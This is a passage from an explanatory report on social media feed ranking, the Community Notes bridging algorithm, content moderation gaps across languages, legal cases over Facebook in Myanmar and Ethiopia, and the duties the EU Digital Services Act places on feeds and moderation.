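Participants in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge started with an average gap of about 40 degrees between the two parties. The algorithms reduced it by 1.5 degrees, or less than 4%. Stray and colleagues compare this reduction with the growth of the gap in the United States, which has been about 0.6 degrees a year, and conclude that it reverses about two and a half years of growth. Both descriptions are correct, but the second makes the effect sound larger because the gap has grown slowly.

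Their better argument is that the experiment diluted the treatment. It couldn't change feeds on phones, where most people use social media, and the average participant spent only about eight and a half minutes a day on the three desktop sites. Piccardi's participants, who were told to use X daily in a browser, averaged 44 minutes. A platform that changed every feed might have several times the effect if the effect grows in proportion to use, but nobody has tested that assumption.

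Stray and colleagues also expect a platform-wide change to spread from user to user, because less polarized people share less polarizing posts. If a ranking rewarded constructive posts, politicians and journalists would also have a reason to write more of them. The evidence that parties adapt to Facebook's ranking makes this plausible, but creators also learn to exploit a formula. The team dropped Perspective's "nuance" score because it mostly measured the length of a comment. A platform that used the score would have encouraged people to write longer posts, even if those posts were hostile.

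The effects of an algorithmic change might last only as long as the algorithm runs, though the announcement calls them "permanent, and potentially compounding". Other ways of reducing polarization, such as a conversation or a video, have an average effect of 5.4 degrees, which wears off. A ranking has the advantage that it can keep working without anyone's effort. But the final survey came three or four months after the algorithms started, and the results don't show the effect growing.

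The samples limit how far all of these estimates generalize. Stray and colleagues screened more than 250,000 people to find 9,386 participants who used Chrome and did at least 30% of their social media use on a computer. About 62% of participants were Democrats or leaned Democratic, and only 53% completed a follow-up survey, though dropout was similar in every group. Among people who hadn't used X just before the experiment, polarization fell by 0.015 SD, which was not significant. The benefit may therefore depend on X, the platform that Piccardi and colleagues also studied. Every participant in these experiments lived in the United States, and most took part during an election campaign, so the results provide little evidence about countries that have many parties or are divided along other lines.

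Some members of the team are now building GreenEarth, an open-source project that will offer such feeds on Bluesky and related apps. The project could show whether people choose to keep using these feeds, but it won't settle the question about creators unless enough people switch to change creators' incentives.

### Classifier errors and legitimate anger

How well a re-ranker works depends on how it scores items. In *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*, Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) had three language models reorder YouTube's recommended videos, using the viewing histories of 97 Americans. When instructed only to match videos to the user's history, the models narrowed the range of political views near the top of the list. Two of them also moved conspiratorial or extreme videos up the list for people who had watched such videos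 before.

Adding instructions to broaden the range of views and demote such videos substantially reduced the problem in all three models. The new lists matched users' interests less well than the unrestricted ones, but better than YouTube's own order. No viewers saw these lists, so the test can't show any effect on attitudes. It does show that a few sentences of instructions, which users would never see, can substantially change what a feed recommends.

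Ghasemian and colleagues used a language model to label videos as conspiratorial or extreme. It found 88% of the videos that human judges had labelled that way, but the judges agreed with only 62% of its flags. If a platform demoted every flagged video, 38% of those demotions would be mistakes. The two main human raters didn't agree well with each other either (0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so part of the difficulty is that the category itself is hard to apply.

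Errors would do more damage if they fell mostly on one side. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant difference in effect between Democrats and Republicans, and they describe the approach as bipartisan. But that result concerns readers, and a classifier could reduce hostility equally among readers in both parties while demoting far more posts by writers in one of them.

Even a perfect classifier would demote some anger that a democracy needs. Perspective's definition of moral outrage covers anger, disgust or frustration at people who seem to violate the author's ethical standards. That includes both a racist rant and an angry post by a resident who has just learned that her council hid a report on contaminated water. In Helberger's critical model, a feed should make room for people like her, and agonists would object to treating her anger as a defect.

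Stray and colleagues reply that they want to make conflict constructive, not eliminate it. The weights in Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic partly support this. Reasoning counts for 1/6 and moral outrage for −1/18, so a post with the top score for both would still gain about 0.11. The resident's furious post could rise in the feed if she explained her anger, but it would sink if she only vented, and sink further if the tool also detected insults.

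The eight-attitude scale is harder to defend on this point. In an exploratory analysis, Piccardi and colleagues found that three of the attitudes predicted colder feelings towards the other party: partisan animosity, biased evaluation of facts and opposition to bipartisanship. The estimate for opposition to bipartisanship was the largest, but very imprecise. Yet refusing to work with the other party is an ordinary political position, and sometimes a principled one. Demoting posts that express it may reduce hostility by hiding a real disagreement.

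Jia told Northeastern University's news site that possible censorship concerns were why the X experiment removed no posts. The downranked posts stayed in the feed for anyone who scrolled far enough, but participants saw 91% fewer of them, which is close to removal for an author who wants to reach the public.

Add News avoids most of this problem because it doesn't penalize anyone for being angry, and it reduced polarization about as much as demoting toxic posts did. But its users reported the largest decline in their experience of the platforms.

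## How does bridging-based ranking find what opposing groups both approve?

Bridging-based ranking rewards content that wins approval from people who usually disagree with one another, so a platform doesn't have to define hostility, as it would to demote hostile posts. The Diverse Approval feed that Stray and colleagues tested used a language model to predict approval, but Community Notes, the crowdsourced fact-checking system on X, uses people's ratings. Contributors write short notes that correct a post or add context, and other contributors rate them. An algorithm then selects which notes everyone sees beneath the post, but it doesn't rank the feed.

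The system began in 2021 as Twitter's Birdwatch, which at first counted votes. A note needed 84% of its ratings to be "helpful", according to *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022), a paper by the Twitter staff who designed the replacement for vote counting. Under such a rule, a large enough majority can publish any note it likes. According to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), Twitter switched to bridging on 28 February 2022 and told contributors in a banner that majority rule would no longer decide a note's status.

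### The Community Notes model

The algorithm predicts the rating that each rater u would give each note n:

r̂ = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤfₙ

A rating of "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The global mean, μ, reflects how readily raters call notes helpful. The rater term, iᵤ, reflects how generous this rater is, and the note term, iₙ, reflects how helpful raters find this note after accounting for the other terms. The viewpoint factors, fᵤ and fₙ, place the rater and the note on a line. Their product is positive if both are on the same side of zero and negative if they are on opposite sides.

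The system finds the numbers that best reproduce the ratings, without any data on raters' politics, and raters who judge notes alike end up with similar factors. Community Notes uses the product of the factors to separate partisan support from broader approval, whereas an ordinary recommender would use it to show people what suits their views. The note is then scored on iₙ.

The search minimizes the squared prediction errors plus a penalty on large numbers, known as regularization. The penalty is 0.15 times the square of each mean, rater term and note term, but only 0.03 times the square of each viewpoint factor. Explaining a rating by viewpoint therefore adds less penalty, so the search favors that explanation where the ratings allow it. A note gets a high note term only if raters with different viewpoints support it.

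The threshold for the note term was 0.40 in 2022. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) reports that the core model still uses 0.40 and also requires the note's viewpoint factor to lie between −0.5 and 0.5. X recalculates the scores every hour, and a note can gain or lose its place for two weeks after it is written.

X has since added other models to the core one. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) lists models for particular topics and groups of raters, each with a single viewpoint factor. In November 2025, X introduced the "Gaussian scorer", which can publish notes that have fewer ratings. In Laprevotte's reconstruction of the core model, only 59.2% of the notes that X published passed both thresholds. X probably published some of the others through the newer models, though the reconstruction is also imperfect.

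Outsiders can check these decisions far better than they can check X's feed, because X publishes the notes and ratings as well as the code. *Request a Note* (2025) reproduced 99.7% of note statuses, before X introduced the Gaussian scorer. That figure is a little less impressive than it looks, because labelling every note "needs more ratings" would be right almost 90% of the time.

### A worked example

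In a simple example that ignores the penalty for now, the global mean is 0.3, the rater terms are zero, and two camps have viewpoints of +1 and −1. Everyone in the first camp rates Note X helpful, and everyone in the second rates it unhelpful. Eight in ten raters in each camp rate Note Y helpful and the rest rate it unhelpful, so its average rating is 0.8 in each camp.

Each camp gives one equation per note:

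- Note X: 0.3 + iₙ + fₙ = 1 and 0.3 + iₙ − fₙ = 0, so iₙ = 0.2 and fₙ = 0.5.
- Note Y: 0.3 + iₙ + fₙ = 0.8 and 0.3 + iₙ − fₙ = 0.8, so iₙ = 0.5 and fₙ = 0.

Now let the first camp have nine times as many raters as the second.

| | First camp | Second camp | Average of all ratings | Note term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note X | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Note Y | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Twitter's old 84% rule would publish Note X and reject Note Y. Bridging does the opposite, because only Note Y's term exceeds 0.40. The sizes of the camps don't affect the note terms, since each camp still supplies one equation.

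The number of ratings does matter once the penalty returns. Laprevotte calculates that the penalty works like adding about nine ratings of zero helpfulness to every note:

iₙ = r̄ × k / (k + 8.97)

Here k is the number of ratings, and r̄ is the average rating after subtracting the mean, the rater terms and the viewpoint product. For Note Y, r̄ is 0.5. With ten ratings, its note term would be only 0.26, and it would need 36 ratings to reach the 0.40 threshold. Whether a note passes therefore depends on how much attention it gets as well as how widely people approve of it. This protects against publishing a note based on only a few people's ratings, but it delays publication.

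### Accurate, late and mostly unseen

The notes that appear are generally good. In a survey by Wojcik and colleagues, Twitter users who saw a note were about 26% less likely to agree with the misleading tweet. An earlier survey found reductions of 41% for notes chosen by bridging and 22% for those chosen by the 84% vote. The 41% is probably too high, because the team used that survey to choose among algorithms. Republicans found the bridging notes about ten percentage points more helpful than the alternatives, and Democrats about three.

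Outside researchers have also found notes accurate and effective. Laprevotte cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines accurate, and other studies in which notes reduced resharing of misleading posts by 45% to 62%.

But notes have tended to appear after about 80% of a post's engagement has happened. If a note then halves what remains, it prevents only a tenth of the total. This may be why another study cited by Laprevotte found that the programme's roll-out had a limited effect on overall engagement with misinformation. Estimates of the average delay range from 26 to 65.7 hours, according to the Oversight Board's *Community Notes* (2026), an opinion from the body that Meta funds to review its moderation decisions. The Board also cites research on five accounts that spread false claims during the 2024 riots in Southport, England, which found that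 one of their 1,060 posts at the height of the riots received a note.

X published only 91,670, or 10.7%, of the 857,256 notes that people and AI programs wrote between November 2025 and August 2026. Many of the others may not have deserved publication, but Laprevotte found 529,847 notes in X's data that passed every core test except the note-term threshold. About a third of those would pass if they kept receiving similar ratings. Among the older notes in this third, 44.3% received no ratings that counted after their first day.

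Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its evidence is stronger than that of at least five previously published notes on all eight measures used, such as the support from each side. In a test on X's past data, this added 35,945 notes. Raters whom X had invited at random judged them about as helpful as the notes that only X's system published (85.8% against 86.5%). Notes that both systems published would have appeared a median of 0.9 hours sooner, a modest gain compared with a delay of a day or more. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, attribute part of the delay to the model giving all raters equal influence, and propose giving more influence to raters whose ratings are more informative.

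### Notes written by AI

X began allowing AI programs to submit notes in 2025, though people still rate them. Early in 2026, AI wrote about 22.9% of the notes rated helpful, according to Indicator, a news site that covers online deception. In the first three weeks of May, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of the helpful notes. Authorship was already concentrated in 2024, when the top 1% of authors wrote almost a third of helpful notes, but that group was far larger than eight accounts.

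These AI-written notes have passed the same test as human ones, so there is no reason to assume they are worse. But AI can write notes much faster than people can rate them, and a shortage of ratings was already holding notes back. The Oversight Board also worries that AI programs trained on overlapping data will produce similar notes and crowd out minority views.

Another risk is that contributors can see a note before raters have finished judging it, so a false claim can spread through screenshots. The Columbia Journalism Review describes this happening with an AI-written note about the "No Kings" protests. Meta told the Board that it doesn't plan to accept notes from AI programs, although people may use AI to help write their own.

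### Meta replaces its fact-checkers

On 7 January 2025, Meta announced it would end its US partnerships with professional fact-checkers and introduce notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, using X's open-source algorithm. Zuckerberg presented the change as a return to free expression. The first notes appeared and the US fact-checking programme closed three weeks after testing began in March, according to the Buenos Aires Times (2026).

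When a fact-checker rated a post false, Meta reduced its reach, and software could apply the same label to copies. A note does not reduce a post's reach, and every copy needs its own note and ratings. But notes can correct politicians, whose posts Meta did not allow its fact-checkers to flag.

In September 2025, Meta reported 15,000 notes, of which it had published 6%, or about 900. A year later it reported more than 50,000 notes. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, compares that total with the 49 million pieces of content that carried fact-checking labels in the European Union in 2025. The comparison is uneven because one fact-check can label many copies, but Meta gave up that advantage in the United States.

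Meta says Community Notes now labels twice as many posts a day as the US fact-checking programme did. But the notes seem to address different posts. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, looked at posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025. Only 3.0% of those on Instagram had a note, compared with 20.5% on X. Meta replied that its programme is newer and needs time.

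The 2026 midterms were the first nationwide US vote since the switch. For *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, Mantzarlis collected 6,519 notes from the month before the vote and classified about a quarter as political. Some corrected politicians' claims, but many offered opinions or unnecessary context. Mantzarlis had to gather the notes from a feed behind Meta's website because the company had not released the full data it had told the Oversight Board it planned to publish. None of these figures show whether Meta's users believe or share fewer false claims than they did under the fact-checkers.

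In September 2026, Meta began testing notes in 16 Latin American countries, where professional fact-checking continues for now. The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026) reported that the Board responded that notes are not a sufficient replacement and asked Meta to keep both. One practical reason to do so is that contributors on X often cite fact-checkers as sources, so cutting fact-checkers' funding could weaken the notes too.

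### When a true note divides people

Suppose Note X is accurate, but the second camp rejects it because it contradicts their party. Its note term is still 0.2, because the model's only information about truth comes from raters. A camp that refuses to accept a fact can therefore keep the correction hidden. One study cited by the Board examined misleading posts on X for which someone had proposed an accurate note, and found that 74% never displayed it. Slow or scarce ratings account for some of these cases, but Mündges argues that partisans block accurate notes even on viral posts with thousands of ratings.

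The case for consensus is that a correction does little good if its audience distrusts the source. Wojcik and colleagues cite a survey in which about 70% of Republicans thought that fact-checkers favour one side. Their own survey found that notes worked about equally well on members of both parties. This is a good reason to show notes that win broad approval, but a poor one for making broad approval the only route to a correction, since the most divisive claims are often the ones that matter most in an election.

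### Groups that the model overlooks

Agreement between two large camps can also harm a third group. For example, a misleading note might be about an ethnic minority that makes up a tenth of the raters in each camp. If the minority rate it 0 and everyone else rates it 1, its average is 0.9 in both camps. With the same global mean as before, its note term is 0.6, higher than Note Y's. The Board warns that a shared prejudice can serve as the "bridge" in this way.

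The system's filter for unreliable raters could make the problem worse. In the 2022 design, the final calculation excluded raters if fewer than 66% of their early ratings matched the notes' provisional labels. A minority rater who kept objecting to popular but misleading notes about her community could fall below that threshold and lose her influence.

A single line also represents people's views poorly when they disagree about several things. The model learns whichever division best explains the ratings. According to an expert the Board consulted, that division could be over support for a football star rather than the country's main political conflict. Twitter's team considered adding a second factor in 2022, but it reduced the prediction error only from 0.076 to 0.073, so they kept one factor and expected to add more as the data grew.

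Andreou and Sirivianos repeated the exercise with 212.9 million ratings and found that a second factor did improve predictions. They interpret this factor, which is largely independent of left and right, as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided left from right, X published 71.5% of the least divisive on this second axis and 11.7% of the most divisive. The one-axis model treats notes that people who trust institutions love and sceptics hate much like mediocre notes.

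Some of those notes may be less helpful, as Andreou and Sirivianos acknowledge, and adding a second axis wouldn't settle which ones to publish. Requiring a note to win approval across every division would let more groups block it, while requiring approval only across the largest division would leave the others unaddressed. In a country divided by religion, language and caste as well as party, whoever chooses the axes decides whose objections count. The Board advises Meta to use extreme caution where the divisions behind political violence can't be represented on a single axis.

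### Coordinated raters

Bridging makes it harder for one faction to publish a note alone, but a group can still try to suppress one. The Columbia Journalism Review reports that a conspiracy account called Shadow of Ezra asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate a note on one of its posts as unhelpful. The note had reached "helpful" status about three hours after its author proposed it, and lost that status about a day later. The timing doesn't prove that the appeal caused the change, but the journalists found at least twenty other appeals by this channel and another. In simulations that Laprevotte cites, coordinated groups making up 5% to 20% of raters could suppress the helpful notes they targeted.

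Attackers can also pretend to disagree. They rate other notes in ways that place their accounts on opposite sides of the line, then all approve the same note. According to *Gaming Consensus* (2026), X looks for groups of accounts that rate together and briefly holds back newly successful notes to collect more ratings. Meta told the Board that it had found no coordinated manipulation of its notes, but outsiders can't check this without the ratings.

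Publishing notes faster can make it harder for attackers to suppress notes but easier for them to get their own choices published. In Laprevotte's tests, a single established account could suppress 24.4% of the notes it targeted under X's present system, but 5.6% with the proposed rule added. Five accounts working together could get 4.0% of their chosen notes published under the present system, but 17.7% with the rule.

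## Does moderation work equally well across languages and regions?

A platform can apply the same rules everywhere and still protect some people much less than others. To remove or demote posts, platforms rely on software that recognizes violations and people who check its work, and they have less of both for Kiswahili or Quechua than for English. As a result, they can miss more of the abuse aimed at speakers of such languages and also take down more of those speakers' innocent posts.

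### One rule, two classifiers

Suppose two languages each have 100,000 posts, 1,000 of which break a rule. In the first, the classifier catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 1% of the other posts. In the second, it catches 50% and wrongly flags 5%.

| | First language | Second language |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 900 | 500 |
| Violations missed | 100 | 500 |
| Innocent posts flagged | 990 | 4,950 |
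| Share of flags that are right | 48% | 9% |

Innocent posts outnumber violations by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces many mistakes. Raising the threshold in the second language would flag fewer innocent posts but miss more violations. Having people check every flag would work better, but they would have to read 5,450 posts in the second language, compared with 1,890 in the first, and would find fewer violations.

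Real violations can be rarer than this. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), native speakers labeled 540,000 tweets posted in eight languages over 24 hours in September 2022. On average, 0.29% were hateful. At that rate, about 21% of the first classifier's flags would be correct, and about 3% of the second's.

### Why some languages get the weaker classifier

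Classifiers learn from examples, and most of the available text is in English. Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur (2025) report in *Content Moderation in the Global South* that about 64% of websites are in English, although only 16% of the world's people speak it. They spent 18 months studying moderation in Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US civil liberties group. All four languages are "low-resource", meaning that they lack good and varied training data. Tamil is low-resource even though it has more than 80 million speakers.

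The available training data often differ from the way people write online. Much of the Tamil training text comes from government documents and classical literature, while users write colloquial Tamil in Latin letters and mix it with English. North Africans also write Arabic in Latin letters, and young Kiswahili speakers use Sheng, a variety that gains new words quickly. Some Quechua varieties are very different from one another, and even speakers of the same variety spell words differently. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) notes that most safety tests contain no mixed-language text, so a platform can test its classifier without discovering the problem.

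Translating posts into a better-resourced language is one shortcut for moderating them. One company representative told Elswah and colleagues that the company sometimes machine-translated Quechua posts into Spanish for review. This practice surprised many of the language experts they interviewed. Moderators in the Tamil study had to judge posts machine-translated into English without knowing the original language.

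Some gaps in moderation come from the rules themselves, so no classifier can fix them. Tamil users complained that platforms left up caste-based harassment because policies written in the United States didn't list caste as a protected characteristic. Former Quechua moderators described offensive terms that had no Spanish equivalent, so they couldn't point to a clear violation.

For *Think Outside the Data*, Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha interviewed 22 AI experts on the same four languages and also examined systemic causes beyond missing data. The two projects share an author and languages, so they aren't fully independent evidence.

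### What users in four languages report

Elswah and colleagues also surveyed 562 frequent social media users in ten countries.

| Language | Estimated speakers | Concerned about hate speech | Had content removed or restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | 80 million | 82% | 58% |
| Quechua | 10 million | 77% | 42% |
| Maghrebi Arabic | 100 million | 77% | 41% |
| Kiswahili | 80 million | 76% | 22% |

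Tamil users mostly suspected that platforms wanted to silence them, while Kiswahili users mainly said they had broken the rules. The survey can't show that moderation is worse in these languages than in English, because it had no English-speaking comparison group. Users may also not know why a post disappeared or whether it broke a rule.

The interviews with Quechua speakers allow a more direct comparison, since many of them also post in Spanish. Some said that when they expected a platform to restrict a post in Spanish, they wrote it in Quechua instead, because Quechua posts often went unmoderated. The same gap leaves them less protected from harassment, and users reported facing more of it when they posted in Quechua.

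### Language models as moderators

Large language models could in principle help, because they can follow written rules without thousands of labelled examples in each language. Tonneau and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-5.1, a 2025 OpenAI model, to classify the tweets without giving it any examples. To catch a large share of the hateful tweets, it also wrongly flagged a great many others. The older, specially trained classifiers had the same problem at every threshold, and the systems did especially badly in non-European languages. But they also did worse in English than in several other European languages, so plentiful data doesn't guarantee a good result.

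Many of the mistakes came from tweets that were rude but didn't attack a protected group. These made up 38% of the tweets that the best specialized classifiers ranked in the top 0.5% for hatefulness. The classifiers also flagged people who were quoting hate to criticize it.

The classifiers were much better at ranking tweets for human review. About half of all hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores. If 290 of 100,000 tweets were hateful, a reviewer who read the 3,200 with the highest scores would find about 145 of them, or one in every 22 tweets read. A reviewer who read tweets at random would find about one in every 345.

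Smaller tests help show where models fail. *Large Language Models for Toxic Language Detection in Low-Resource Balkan Languages* (2025) tested four models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on 4,500 YouTube and TikTok comments in Serbian, Croatian and Bosnian. The models misread slang, sarcasm and comments in mixed scripts. The paper also compared results with and without a short description of the video, since a comment can be harmless under one video and cruel under another.

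All of these models have successors that may do better, especially if given examples and local guidance. Some of the difficulty would remain, because people who speak the language also disagree about which posts are hateful.

### Who reads the flagged posts

A platform could make up for a weak classifier by hiring more moderators, but the number it employs in each language doesn't necessarily match the need. Tonneau and colleagues simulated a system in which software ranks tweets by likely hatefulness and early engagement, and three moderators then check each of the top tweets. The researchers took the number of moderators per language from X's late 2023 report under the DSA, the EU's main law on online platforms, and assumed that moderators spent 31% of their work on hate speech.

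With that staff, the system would have prevented 24.5% of engagement with hateful tweets, averaged over the six languages for which X reported numbers. X gave none for Indonesian or Turkish. English, French and German users would have had meaningful protection, but Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese would have been "effectively unmoderated". Spanish and Portuguese are widely spoken, so scarce training data can't be the whole explanation.

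Arabic would need at least ten times as many moderators as German for similar protection. Much of this difference arises because there were about nine times as many tweets in Arabic. The effect of weak classifiers is clearer in the cost estimates. Preventing 80% of engagement with hate would cost about 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue in English and 7.9% in all eight languages. If the combined figure is the sum of the separate ones, the other seven languages would cost about five times as much as English, although together they had slightly fewer tweets. The estimates are imprecise, but they suggest why a company watching its costs might neglect those languages.

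The simulation assumes that each person reviews 100 tweets an hour, or 800 in an eight-hour day. This is close to the real workload. Moderators told Elswah and colleagues that they had to review 700 to 1,000 items a day, which leaves about half a minute for each. But Tonneau and colleagues probably overstate the staff needed, because they assume that three people check every post, which platforms are unlikely to require.

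Many moderators also review posts in dialects or from countries other than their own. A Tunisian may review posts from the Gulf, and Kenyans handle most of the Kiswahili content from Tanzania because outsourcing companies hire locally to avoid visa problems. Their decisions become training data for the classifiers, so a moderator's misunderstanding can keep causing errors after that moderator leaves.

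Even so, Twitter may not have removed more hate in English. Five months after the tweets appeared, only 20.4% of the hateful ones were gone, including those that users had deleted themselves, and Tonneau and colleagues found no clear difference by language. Hateful tweets were so rare in the sample that only a large difference would have been detectable. Still, Twitter seems to have removed little hate in any of the eight languages, which is evidence against the idea that moderation is good in English and poor in other languages. None of the eight is as poorly resourced as Quechua, however, so the audit can't rule out wider gaps elsewhere.

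### Myanmar and Ethiopia

The best-known failures involve Facebook in countries during ethnic violence. Elswah and colleagues cite Myanmar and Tigray, Ethiopia, as places where poor moderation contributed to violence. Courts have so far decided little about Facebook's role in it.

On 19 November 2026, the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, ruled by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, in 2017. According to LiveLaw's *Myanmar Committed Genocide Against Rohingyas* (2026), it held that decades of discrimination and hate speech had contributed to the genocidal acts. The judgment discusses how Myanmar used Facebook, but the court has no jurisdiction over companies, as Solomon (2026) explains in *The ICJ Has Ruled on Myanmar’s Genocide. What About Facebook?*

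Two Rohingya women sued Meta in the United States. They argued that Facebook's design encouraged anti-Rohingya posts, which spread after the service arrived in Myanmar in 2011 and incited attacks on them and their villages. In April 2026, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected their case in *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms*. It relied on Section 230, a US law that protects online companies from liability as publishers of what their users post. The court's central reasoning was that promoting posts because people engage with them is part of publishing, according to MediaPost's *Court Won't Revive Lawsuit Against Meta Over Rohingya Genocide*.

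The court therefore never decided whether Facebook's ranking contributed to the violence. Its judges also signalled concern about how far Section 230 reaches, according to the Daily Journal's *9th Circuit judges question scope of Section 230 protections* (2026). Curley's *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling* (2026) reports that the women asked the full court to rehear the case and that Meta opposed the request in June.

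*Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026) describes how Facebook posts in October 2021 identified Meareg Amare, a chemistry professor, as Tigrayan and linked him to the party fighting the government. Commenters called him a "snake" and urged one another to act quickly. Three weeks after the first post, men followed him home and shot him dead. A keyword filter would have had trouble with such comments, because "snake" is not a slur in itself and became dangerous when aimed at a man identified as Tigrayan during the fighting.

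In December 2022, his son, Abrham Meareg, filed a petition in Kenya jointly with the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan legal organization, and Fisseha Tekle, an Amnesty International legal adviser who had also been targeted in posts. They allege that Meta's algorithms amplified hateful content during the Tigray war. Meta replied that it isn't registered in Kenya and that under its terms of service such disputes go to US courts. The High Court refused to dismiss the case because Facebook's moderation centre in Nairobi was operating when the petition was filed. The court was due to hear Meta's objections to new evidence on 12 November 2026. It has not yet decided whether Meta is liable.

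Language was probably only part of the problem in Ethiopia. Gathimba, who is critical of Meta, writes that Facebook preferred "soft actions" to removing hateful posts because removals might hurt its "meaningful social interactions" figures, the same measure that rewarded political attacks elsewhere. Ethiopian organizations that Meta chose as trusted partners also said it was complacent about the posts they reported. If these accounts are right, Meta already had people who understood the posts, and a better classifier would not have solved the problem by itself.

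### When annotators disagree

Researchers evaluate a classifier by comparing its output with human labels, so unreliable labels make the evaluation unreliable. Tonneau and colleagues had three native speakers label each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral, using Twitter's definition of hate instead of their own. The speakers agreed only moderately, with an overall score of 0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement.

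Agreement among annotators was high in Turkish (0.65) and German (0.62), and low in Spanish (0.36), Portuguese (0.38), English (0.42) and Arabic (0.43). The last four are spoken across many countries, and the researchers tried to recruit annotators from different places for them. When they took English tweets from one country at a time, agreement rose to between 0.50 and 0.64. This suggests that people who share a language but not a country read the same post differently. The evidence is thin, though. Indonesian, spoken mainly in one country, also scored only 0.43, and with three annotators per group, one unusual annotator can change the result.

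Moderators sometimes disagree about a post because one of them has misunderstood it. A Tunisian moderator might miss a threat in Gulf dialect, for example, and someone from the Gulf could correct the mistake. But people can also disagree about whether to allow a post that they all understand. Moderators told Elswah and colleagues that TikTok would remove a video of a woman in short sleeves if it came from a Gulf country but allow it if it came from Tunisia. It also let Kenyans, but not Tanzanians, post about khat, a plant that people chew as a stimulant.

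Labels are usually decided by majority vote, which hides this difference. If three annotators from the Gulf object to the short sleeves and two Tunisians don't, the label becomes "violation", and a classifier that agrees with the Tunisians is scored as wrong. Recording where annotators come from and comparing the groups' labels would make it easier to tell a careless label from a real difference in norms.

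### Local expertise and local rules

The least controversial remedy is to have native speakers build and test the systems. Annotators who knew the regional culture labeled AfriHate, a 2025 collection of hate speech and abuse in 15 African languages, and models' performance on it depended heavily on the language. *SEAHateCheck* (2026) offers tests for low-resource languages of Southeast Asia, and *LionGuard 2* (2025) describes small moderation models adapted to local use. Researchers in all four language communities that Elswah studied had built similar resources, but they said few companies used them.

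Another approach is to give a general model a community's own knowledge when it judges a post. *Mod-Guide* (2026) does this for speech that is insensitive to indigenous ethnic and religious minorities. Members of these communities supply texts, the system finds passages relevant to a post, and a language model uses them to give feedback. This is cheaper than training a new model, and the community can update the texts as slurs and events change.

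Adapting the rules to each region is riskier than adapting only the tools. Meta, X and YouTube mostly apply one set of rules worldwide, which company representatives defended as a way to treat users equally and resist governments that want to silence critics. TikTok's local rules take more account of culture, but Elswah and colleagues warn that they can suppress speech about women's rights or LGBTQ+ issues where it offends prevailing norms. Local rules are also harder to apply, and several moderators couldn't remember which interpretation belonged to which region.

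A "regional view" can also leave out people within the region. One Indian social media company bans criticism in Tamil of Periyar, a philosopher widely admired in South India, but allows the same criticism in other Indian languages. The rule is meant to respect Tamil culture, but it gives Tamil speakers who disagree with Periyar less freedom to criticize him than other Indians have.

JamiiForums, a Tanzanian platform, avoids some of these mistakes by assigning moderators to posts from their own country and relying mainly on people instead of software. Elswah and colleagues found that its users were largely satisfied. But it has only three million users, and even moderators who know a country well must decide which of its citizens' norms to enforce. *Mod-Guide* has the same difficulty, because its advice depends on which members of a minority contribute the texts. If religious leaders write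 most of them, the model may treat a young woman's criticism of those leaders as an insult to the whole community.

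## What does European law demand of feeds and moderation?

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) lets platforms decide how to order lawful posts, but requires them to explain their ranking and give reasons for their moderation decisions. The largest platforms must also offer an alternative ranking, and look for and reduce harm that their systems could do to society, including to elections.

The law has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023 and to most others since February 2024. By early December 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, had fined three companies under it: X for breaking transparency rules, and the online marketplaces Temu and AliExpress over illegal products. It had not fined anyone for how a social media feed ranks posts, though several such cases were under way.

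### Explaining the ranking and offering another

The final text, published by the Council of the EU, sets stricter duties for larger platforms. The Commission designates a platform as "very large" if it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population.

| Article | Who must comply | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | Any service that hosts users' content | Give reasons for removing or demoting it |
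| 20 | Platforms, except small firms | Handle complaints about such decisions free of charge |
| 27 | Platforms, except small firms | Disclose the main ranking criteria and any options |
| 34 | Very large platforms | Assess systemic risks at least once a year |
| 35 | Very large platforms | Reduce those risks |
| 38 | Very large platforms | Offer a feed not based on profiling |

Under Article 27, a platform must name the criteria that matter most to its ranking and explain why they matter more than others, but it doesn't have to publish the weights. It could probably comply by stating that posts likely to get replies rank higher and explaining why, so X went further than required when it released its code. If a platform offers several rankings, users must be able to switch between them at any time, directly from the part of the app where the ranking appears.

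Article 38 uses EU data protection law's definition of profiling. This definition covers automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict things such as a person's interests or behaviour. The feed that the article requires as an alternative to profiling doesn't have to be chronological, although people often describe the article as a right to a chronological feed. A platform could also comply by ranking posts by their total number of likes, which might show everyone the same insulting posts if those are popular. The article also doesn't require the alternative to be the default.

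### Reasons and appeals

Article 17 covers demotion as well as removal. When a platform restricts a post because it is illegal or breaks the platform's rules, it must tell the author:

- what it did and, where relevant, for how long and in which countries
- the facts behind the decision
- whether software helped to make it
- which law or rule the post broke
- how to challenge the decision

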